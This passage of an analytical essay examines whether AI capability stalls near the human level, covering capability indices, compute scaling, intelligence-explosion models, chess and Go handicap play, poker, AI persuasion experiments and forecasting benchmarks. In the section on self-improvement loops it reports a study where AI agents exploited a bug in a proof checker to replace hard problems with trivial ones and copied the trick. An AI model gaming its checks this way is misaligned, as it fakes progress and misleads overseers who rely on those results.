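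All of this also assumes that the slope stays the same above the human level. Models have so far learned mostly from text that people wrote, and it may be much harder to train a model to an IQ of 200 on text by people with IQs between 50 and 150. Genewein and colleagues discuss a related "abstraction barrier". They suggest that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If so, a model trained on today's science might be very good at recombining existing concepts but still rarely invent the next ones. They treat this as an open hypothesis. Practice in simulations and experiments could supply what human text lacks, most easily in fields where a computer can check the answers.

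### What a straight line on an index can show

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has built a more careful scale. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, so it can keep rising after models reach the top of any one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles item response theory. Each model m has a capability C_m, each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a steepness α_b, and the expected score is

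σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the logistic function from the success curves above. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch then stretches the scale so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Models that don't do this improved by 6 points a year.

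The line means that the odds of success on a given benchmark have multiplied by about the same factor each year. Its shape depends on the unit, as with any scale of ability. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI finds that the logarithm of the horizon follows a roughly straight line, but the same data plotted in minutes curve sharply upwards.

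The trend is still useful for short forecasts, because Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into expected scores on particular benchmarks. A forecast of 14 more points can therefore be checked against benchmark results, but it does not predict discoveries or income.

It is partly circular to calculate from the index and the growth of effective compute that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 14 points. Epoch AI estimates software progress from how much less training compute newer models need to reach the same capability. Effective compute therefore depends partly on measured capability, so a neat relationship between the two is partly a product of the method. A relationship with raw training compute would be better evidence.

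### Quality, speed and copies

A developer with ten times the effective compute can divide it among better thinking, faster thinking and more copies. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* suggests a plausible division in which the developer gets three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a twentyfold rise in rank within a profession, enough to take the 2,000th best software engineer to 100th place. For an engineer who is already the best in the world, a further tenfold rise would mean being the best among the engineers of ten Earths.

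The essay argues that rank understates progress beyond the human range. The best Go program, for example, would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths. The essay therefore favors measuring quality in standard deviations of human ability within a profession, and its guess is a gain of about 1.2 for each tenfold increase in computing power. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on several human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each beat the one before by a similar margin in competitive programming and mathematics. Training curves from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, suggest a gain of between two and four standard deviations per tenfold increase.

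On an IQ scale, 1.2 standard deviations would be 18 points, close to the TrackingAI result and about a third of the 50-point guess. The comparison is loose, because people within a profession differ less than people in general. In all of these estimates, ability rises with the logarithm of compute, but the rate differs by a factor of three.

A Redwood Research essay estimates the effect of six tenfold gains, the median guess for software progress in the first year after AI takes over AI research. It starts with 20,000 AI copies that are nearly as good as the best human researchers and work 50 times as fast. A year later there would be 20 million copies, 200 times as fast as people and about six standard deviations above the best of them. The essay allows that returns might diminish sharply a little past the human range, even in fields where the best people are far more productive than good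 ones.

Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of four billion workers, but copies and speed are not interchangeable. One worker who thinks 200 times as fast can do 200 people's tasks in turn. Two hundred ordinary workers can't finish a chain of reasoning 200 times sooner if each step needs the result of the last. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share p of the work can be divided among n workers, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

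1/((1 − p) + p/n).

A 100-day project might consist of 50 days of thinking that a team can divide, 30 days of thinking that must be done in sequence, and 20 days of waiting for experiments.

| Change | Divisible thinking | Sequential thinking | Experiments | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| 1,000 copies | 0.05 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Ten times the speed | 5 | 3 | 20 | 28 |
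| Both | under 0.01 | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Both, and half the experiments | under 0.01 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

A thousand copies only halve the time, and a million would do no better. Thinking ten times faster cuts it by almost three quarters. Neither shortens the 20 days of experiments, because that takes better judgement about what to test.

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay from when GPT-4 was new, explains why better judgement can also shorten the thinking. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many more layers at which such losses multiply. The essay illustrates the value of insight with a puzzle about how far a fly travels as it goes back and forth at 15 miles per hour between two cyclists, who start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour each.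 Adding up the fly's ever shorter trips means summing an infinite series. It is quicker to notice that the cyclists meet after one hour, so the fly travels 15 miles. But a fast enough thinker can sometimes do without the insight. The story goes that von Neumann, when asked, answered instantly and said he had summed the series.

Copies can substitute for quality too, if success is easy to recognise. On the success curves described earlier, a reasoner whose ability a is far below a task's difficulty d has roughly an e^(−(d − a)/s) chance of success per attempt, where s is the width of the curve. Having n copies make independent attempts has about the same effect as raising ability by s × ln(n). A thousand copies are equivalent to a gain of about 6.9 widths, and a million to about 13.8. A task 20 widths above the reasoner's ability would take nearly 500 million attempts. The real gain is smaller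 because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes.

### Many human-level minds

Running more copies matters most if individual models stop improving near the human level. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: greater scale, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. The routes can run in parallel, and the route through large groups doesn't require any single system to outthink the best people.

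They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would almost certainly be a step change. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, there could be ten billion AI instances for every one running today, more than the number of people alive.

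Digital minds have other advantages that grow with computing power. They can take in several books in seconds, think faster on faster hardware, hold far more in working memory and move to better computers without losing anything. A developer can stop and restart a system at will, and can copy everything it has learned along with its design. Copies can also share experience directly, while people have to compress it into speech or writing.

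Several of these advantages address the reasons human organisations lose efficiency as they grow. A copy of an expert doesn't need the months of training that a new employee does. Organisations form hierarchies partly because no human manager can talk to 10,000 people, but an AI manager might be able to. But human groups also gain from members who know and notice different things, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far a group of near-identical models can gain in the same way.

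Amdahl's law limits human organisations as well as groups of AIs, so it counts less against their argument than it seems to. Ten thousand experts cannot divide a sequential proof any better than a million AI copies can. A group that divides work no better than people do could therefore reach the bar if its members think much faster. The case is weaker for problems that need slow experiments, because the human experts would have had ten years to run them.

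### When AI research feeds on itself

An intelligence explosion requires AI systems to speed up AI research faster than further improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this balance as a ratio, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in capacity each time the total research effort so far doubles. When software doubles, the same hardware can do the work of twice as many AI researchers.

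Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Successive doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if r is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes two months. If each doubling needs three times the effort of the last, the next two take 3 months and 4.5 months. If each needs only 1.5 times the effort, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. In that second case, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within eight months, though physical limits would end the process first. Progress could be fast for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

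Forethought relies largely on Epoch's estimates of r from the history of algorithms. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (plausibly anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought raises its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for gains that these studies miss, such as entirely new abilities. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing amount of hardware for experiments and the scenario assumes a fixed amount. The final range includes values above and below 1, and the adjustments are mostly judgement, so the historical data don't settle whether r is above 1.

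Research can have diminishing returns in the everyday sense and still have an r above 1, as in the example where each doubling took 1.5 times the effort. This weakens the common criticism that r should be below 1 because almost all creative work has diminishing returns. In a simple model where ability grows as R^r, with R the total research so far, and the pace of research is proportional to ability, growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, while an r of one half gives steady linear growth. Discoveries in computing often improve efficiency by a percentage, so their effects multiply. Forethought cites an estimate of about 7 for r in computer hardware, though it warns that this may be too high.

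Limited hardware for experiments is a more serious obstacle. Second Thoughts argues that even a million AI Einsteins would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results. Forethought adds that past researchers may have found easy improvements each time hardware reached a new scale, and that no new ones would appear if hardware stayed fixed. But it also argues that better software reduces the compute experiments need, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. This works for quantities that change smoothly with scale, but a small experiment would not reveal the benefit of an idea that helps only at large scale.

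Training time could also slow the loop, since a leading model can take months to train. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one.

Genewein and colleagues raise another problem, which is that a self-improvement loop needs reliable feedback about what counts as an improvement. They describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues, who had a group of AI agents try to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improving system that exploited a flaw in its own tests in this way could appear to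 progress without getting any better.

They are less worried that research gets harder as a field matures. Economists estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Growth in effective compute could multiply the number of artificial researchers by 18 in little more than a year. That would make up for a shortage of researchers, but it would not provide more experiments.

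We can't yet estimate r from measurements of actual acceleration. Epoch AI found that its index sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. The change coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, so a new method could explain it even if AI did none of the research. METR's view that AI accounts for most of a more recent acceleration at Anthropic is a guess. To estimate r, we would need records of how much research effort came from people and machines, as well as how much the models improved.

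### Physical limits on computing

Physics must eventually limit any such loop. Under Landauer's principle, a computer releases at least kT × ln(2) of heat when it erases one bit of information, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. According to the 2026 argument about IQ, this limit is about five tenfold improvements beyond current processors, and silicon chips should stop improving well before reaching it. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

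By the same argument, algorithms might improve tenfold about five more times. Data centres already use around 1% of electricity, so their power use could grow perhaps a hundredfold before it required a larger economy. This brings the total to about 12 tenfold increases, which would add 600 IQ points at 50 points each, or about 216 at 18 points each. The estimate for algorithms is little more than a hunch, but even half the total would allow intelligence far above that of the best humans. The physics of computing therefore rules out unlimited intelligence but gives no reason to expect a plateau near our own level.

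Far larger machines would face a trade-off between copies and speed. The argument's upper bound on computing power in the solar system, with exotic hardware that used all the Sun's power, is about 25 tenfold increases over today's AI chips. But if the machine's parts circled the Sun at the Earth's distance, a signal would take over 16 minutes to cross it. The machine could run an immense number of minds at once, but this delay would prevent it from using all its parts to speed up a single train of thought.

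## Contests against opponents: board games, poker and persuasion

Room for improvement over the best humans is easiest to measure in games, because the rules define success and we can sometimes work out the result of perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved by computer that draughts (checkers) ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had lost fewer than ten games in about forty years, so a perfect player could have done only slightly better. Chess has far more room above the best humans, but the amount depends on how we measure it.

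### Ratings in chess

Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. This is the success curve from earlier, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty and a width s of 400/ln(10), or about 174 points. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

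The computer scientist Ed Felten used these ratings in a 2018 blog post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, to argue against an intelligence explosion. Chess programs' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency had both grown exponentially. Felten found it plausible that designing better machines has similar diminishing returns. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence at time T is roughly proportional to T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line.

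As with other scales of ability, however, the straight line depends on the unit. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so against an opponent of fixed strength, that ratio has grown exponentially. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, and it predicts results well. But a machine's usefulness as a designer of other machines wouldn't necessarily increase in proportion to anything like an Elo rating.

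The best human chess players have ratings of around 2800. CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that plays chess programs against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games in May. The two numbers are not on the same scale, because the programs' ratings come from games against other programs. If they were, a 2800 player could expect to score about one point in 300 games against Stockfish. CCRL also rated the newer Stockfish 18 at 4103 on its list for Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in shuffled positions.

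A newer version could hardly explain a difference of over 300 points. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a test Ed Schröder posted, Stockfish 18 scored about 63% against the nearly four years older Stockfish 15, a lead of only about 90 points. The programs drew 65% of their 3,000 games, and Stockfish 15 won 142.

Draws become more common as programs improve, which compresses the rating scale. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, as draughts is, though nobody has proved it for chess. If so, a perfect player never loses from the normal starting position, and wins only when the opponent makes a losing mistake. If the opponent makes one in half of all games, the perfect player scores 75%, a lead of 191 rating points. The lead falls to 35 points if the opponent makes one in a tenth of games, and to between 3 and 4 points if it is one game in a hundred. Engine testers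 therefore start many games from openings that favour one side, because improvements in a program barely change its results from balanced openings.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess errors, estimated the rating of perfect play at roughly 3600 by extrapolating from the average size of players' mistakes. Programs have passed that number on their own rating lists, which again shows that a rating means little outside the group of players that produced it. The highest achievable rating also depends on style, because many different moves may preserve a draw, and a player who chooses the most confusing one will win more often than one who picks among them at random.

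### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

Odds games, in which the stronger side starts with a piece missing, test this kind of skill. Volunteers for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, run special versions of it for odds games on the website Lichess.

An ordinary chess program looks for the best move against a flawless opponent. When it starts a knight down, every move loses against such an opponent, so it has little reason to prefer a trap to a simple exchange of pieces. The Leela volunteers first adjusted the program's search to expect weaker replies, then trained neural networks on particular handicaps. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes these networks as much stronger than the adjustment alone. The resulting bots avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs them on his home computers, explains in *Hikaru completes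 trilogy with Leela* (2025) that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 against any opponent.

| Leela's handicap | Human's time (plus extra per move) | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 60 minutes (30 seconds) | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | 15 minutes (10 seconds) | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
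| Knight | 3 minutes (2 seconds) | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | Won 8.5 to 0.5 |
| Rook | 90 minutes (30 seconds) | 17 players rated from 1900 to 2463 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | 3 minutes (2 seconds) | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes (1 second) | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Lost 14 to 20 |
| Queen | 1 minute (none) | Players rated over 3000 online | 338 wins, 50 draws, 58 losses |

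Kaufman reported the results against Benjamin and Caruana, and the one-minute games at queen odds, in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The Lenderman result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). People who work on the bots supplied nearly all of these figures, and several of the matches were unofficial, but anyone can look up the games on Lichess.

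Skill can therefore make up for a lot of material when the human has little time. Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, only drew a match of one-minute games in which Leela had no queen. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025), Kaufman reports that Jaan Ehlvest, a former world number five, lost 3 to 1 at the same odds with three minutes per game. Ehlvest was 63 and thought he had moved too fast.

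Small amounts of extra time make a large difference. According to Kaufman, the best players can beat Leela at queen odds if they get one more second per move or start with two minutes instead of one. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kaufman added a second per move to the queen-for-knight contest because strong players scored so badly in the first 300 games. Even with the extra second, Xiong was the only player to finish ahead.

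A rook-odds tournament in Jerusalem was at the other extreme. The humans had 90 minutes, while Leela played at blitz speed, with up to a dozen games at once on one graphics card. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates from the results that an even match in slow chess would need a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. A player rated 2600 is a strong grandmaster, so the world's best should win at knight odds if they have time to think. In fast games against leading grandmasters, Leela performed about 600 points better at rook odds than in Jerusalem. People are usually estimated to play about 500 points worse at that speed, so fast play seems to hurt them more in odds games than in ordinary chess.

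Kaufman values a knight at about three pawns at the start of the game, a rook at four and a queen at eight. On this scale, Leela's skill makes up for a handicap of three pawns against a strong grandmaster in slow chess, and at least eight against top players in one-minute chess. Elo ratings from games between programs don't measure this ability to overcome a handicap, because programs rarely make the mistakes that odds games exploit. An improvement that looks small in games between near-perfect players can therefore still make a large difference against players who make more mistakes.

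The humans who won in Jerusalem exchanged pieces until they reached simple winning endgames, and their accuracy in every win was at least 97%, as judged by Stockfish. Weaker players used other methods. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur rated about 2080 online, lost his rook-odds match to Leela by 11.5 to 2.5 but drew five of the 14 games. In three draws he published, he blocked the position and moved one piece back and forth, a knight in the first game and his king in the other two, and Leela could not break through. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win over the bot using a prepared old opening line that suited it badly. Superior skill is therefore less of an advantage when the weaker side can simplify the contest or keep trying until it finds a weakness.

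### Go and poker

In Go, the weaker player can place handicap stones on the board before play begins. In an even game, the player who moves second normally gets about seven points as compensation. This suggests that moving first is worth half a move and that a whole move is worth about 14 points. Two handicap stones are then worth about 21 of the board's 361 points, and three are worth about 35.

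In January 2018, Tencent's Go program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top player, a two-stone handicap and won in 77 moves. Programs have improved since, and leading professionals are now usually estimated to need two or three stones for an even game against them. Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four against a perfect player. If that guess was right, the programs have little room left to improve, but the professionals who made it had never played anyone much stronger than themselves.

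There is better evidence that Go programs are still far from perfect. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their program won more than 90% of its games against KataGo by luring it into misjudging large circular groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. In ordinary games, the same programs would have beaten any professional. A system can be well above the best humans on average and still have weaknesses that a person can learn to exploit.

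Poker allows a more exact measurement. In heads-up limit hold'em, two players with hidden cards make bets of fixed sizes. Game theory guarantees that some strategy breaks even on average against any opponent, once both players have had each seat equally often. A strategy's exploitability is the average amount per hand that a perfect opponent who knew the strategy could win from it. In 2015 Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin published a strategy called Cepheus, which they computed in 68 days with 4,800 processors. Its exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. With a $10 big blind, a perfect opponent would win an average of less than one cent per hand.

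A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and professionals hope to win about 50. Luck has a far larger effect on a single hand, with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 60 million hands, and luck would still shift their average by about 0.65 thousandths of a big blind. Even a perfect opponent could barely show in a lifetime that Cepheus was beatable, which is why Bowling and his co-authors called the game essentially solved.

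No amount of intelligence could win more than one thousandth of a big blind per hand, on average, from Cepheus, so the plateau here is certain. But this limit applies only to play against Cepheus. An unbeatable strategy isn't designed to win as much as possible from weak players. Someone who noticed that an opponent folded too often could win far more by bluffing than Cepheus would, just as the Leela bots win more from humans by setting traps.

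Poker also shows how chance hides the value of skill. A professional with an edge of 50 thousandths per hand has only about a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 hands. The chance rises to 84% after 10,000 hands and 99.9% after 100,000. The returns to the same skill can look negligible or overwhelming, depending on how often the player can repeat the bet.

The limit for one form of poker does not apply to others. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount, so far more situations can arise. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading specialists in the two-player version by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. That is three times the margin a professional hopes for, but nobody has calculated how much more a perfect player would win.

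### Persuasion

Persuasion also involves an opponent of sorts, but nobody knows what a perfect persuader could achieve. Researchers can only compare persuaders with one another.

The evidence for an early plateau comes from tests of single persuasive messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten US political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people in a randomised survey. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive only because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which leaves little for a still larger model to improve.

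In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations, in which a model can respond to what the reader thinks, as a fixed message cannot. Their three experiments covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 issues. A tenfold increase in model scale raised the average change in opinion by only about 1.6 percentage points. Other methods had larger effects, so model scale was a poor guide to how much room for improvement there was. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%, but these methods also made the models' claims less accurate.

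Neither of these studies tested whether AI could beat the best humans. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, and it covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

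| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average rose by one point, which was not statistically significant. The AI outperformed the highest estimate for any individual human by four points.

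Human talent made only a modest difference. Elite debaters moved people 3.6 points further than random members of the public did, and individuals within each group differed very little. The AI moved people another four to six points further than the debaters did, although the small differences among humans might have suggested that the returns to persuasive skill were almost exhausted.

But most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Across humans and AI systems, the average number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The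 number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

This looks like a ceiling on persuasion per word, close to the level of the best humans. But the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by supplying information, which suits long messages. They did not test which strategy works best in 50-word messages, so a stronger system might still find a better one.

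Writing more can't increase the AI's persuasive effect for long, because readers would run out of time before the AI reached the limit of what it could write. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one, and its effect was 4.2 points larger. If the effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the study's data suggest, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. The unrestricted AI already sent around 1,900 words per conversation, which take an average reader about eight minutes to read. Adding another 4 points would require roughly three times as much text, or 24 minutes of reading in a conversation that now lasts 14 minutes.

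In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI relied on concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This shows that the AI's advantage extends from stated opinions to behaviour, at least when very little money is at stake.

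Most of the effect disappeared within months. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to give. A political campaign could try to compensate by repeating the conversations, but nobody has tested whether the effects accumulate.

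These studies therefore point to limits on what a single message, or one text conversation between strangers, can achieve. They don't establish how far a more capable persuader could go by choosing whom to approach, building trust over years or speaking in person. Human experts might also do better in those settings. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators or politicians might have done better than the people they tested, and that hearing a stranger's voice may make people more or less resistant to the stranger's arguments. They add that mass persuasion may depend more on how many people a message reaches than on how persuasive it is. In an election, both sides can also use the same AI, so much of the effect could cancel out.

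### What games leave out

A chess player who faces Leela cannot bring in a second player, change the rules halfway through or refuse to move without losing. In business or politics, a weaker side can often do all three, or avoid the contest entirely. This freedom may reduce the advantage of superior skill, as blocking the board did for Restrepo. It may also increase that advantage, because a stronger reasoner might find options that no set of rules allows for.

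In chess and Go, both players can also see the whole position. Poker players can't see all the cards, but they know exactly which cards exist and how likely each one is to be dealt. A negotiator may not know what the other side wants or who else is bidding, and events that neither side can foresee may decide the outcome of a long-range strategy.

The other great difference between board games and persuasion is how easily an AI can practise. When DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in 2017, it played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Each game gave it a correct result to learn from, with almost no effort. Hackenburg and colleagues took seven months to collect fewer than 19,000 conversations, and at that rate 44 million would take more than a thousand years. Companies with popular chatbots could gather that many very quickly, since hundreds of millions of people use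 chatbots each week. But they usually wouldn't learn whether users had changed their minds, let alone whether the change lasted.

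## Prediction under noise, chaos and missing data

Researchers could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win from Cepheus, a program that plays limit hold'em. Forecasts of partly random events also have a limit on how accurate they can be, but calculating it requires knowing the true probabilities, which almost nobody does outside games.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

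p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term disappears if the forecaster gets the chance exactly right. The first term, the irreducible error, remains. Suppose every event in a contest has a true chance of 0.8 or 0.2. The first term is then always 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so no forecaster can average below 0.16 over a long contest. Someone who averages 0.18 has already made 0.07 of the 0.09 possible improvement over always guessing 50%.

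In a real contest, an observer sees only the 0.18 and can't tell how much of it anyone could remove.

### More information lowers the floor

The main reply is that any such floor depends on what information the forecaster has. Suppose the events with a chance of 0.8 are elections in which one candidate leads the polls. A forecaster who also follows local news might learn that the lead is solid in three quarters of them, where the chance is 0.95, and shaky in the rest, where it is 0.35. The average is still 0.8, but the lowest achievable score falls from 0.16 to about 0.09. Even a coin toss becomes partly predictable to someone who can measure how the coin leaves the hand.

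A better reasoner could therefore beat the apparent floor by finding information that others miss. It could also learn more from information everyone has, although working out everything the data imply may take more computation than is practical.

But as Chollet's ceiling implies, no reasoner can extract information that the data don't contain. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. It would need other evidence to choose that hypothesis. Three frames give roughly one measurement of acceleration, and near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. The superintelligence might, however, be much better than people at deciding which evidence to collect.

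### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor made the idea of an error floor testable in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think human limitations matter as much as they do in chess in only a few real-world tasks. In many other tasks, such as forecasting and persuasion, they expect irreducible error to be high and human performance to be close to the limit already. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. Their prediction about persuasion is about getting people to act against their own interests, which the experiments with policy opinions and £1 donations did not test.

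In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander calls forecasting a great test case for whether AI will stop improving at the human level, although he generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, he reasons, there may be something special about that level, and superhuman research might also be out of reach for a while. If AI keeps improving, he would expect the same in other skills. He expects a decisive answer within two years.

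But AI forecasters could also stall near the human level for reasons unrelated to any floor on prediction error. They learn from text that people wrote, and they often rely on market prices that people set.

Some people forecast better than others, which shows that ordinary forecasters are not at the limit of what can be predicted. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the most accurate people in large forecasting tournaments, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which was about trained humans.

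### Forecasting competitions

Several early claims that AI matched superforecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known, which a search for background material can reveal. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking only about future events. Half its questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

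In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On an early leaderboard for dataset questions, where looking up many figures helps, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above them on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

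Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is small. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which constant guesses of 50% score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives scores of 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters on 11 August, a difference of about 0.005 on the Brier scale. The superforecasters' score had fallen from 80.3 in April, although their forecasts had not changed, because the index adjusts for the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had become harder.

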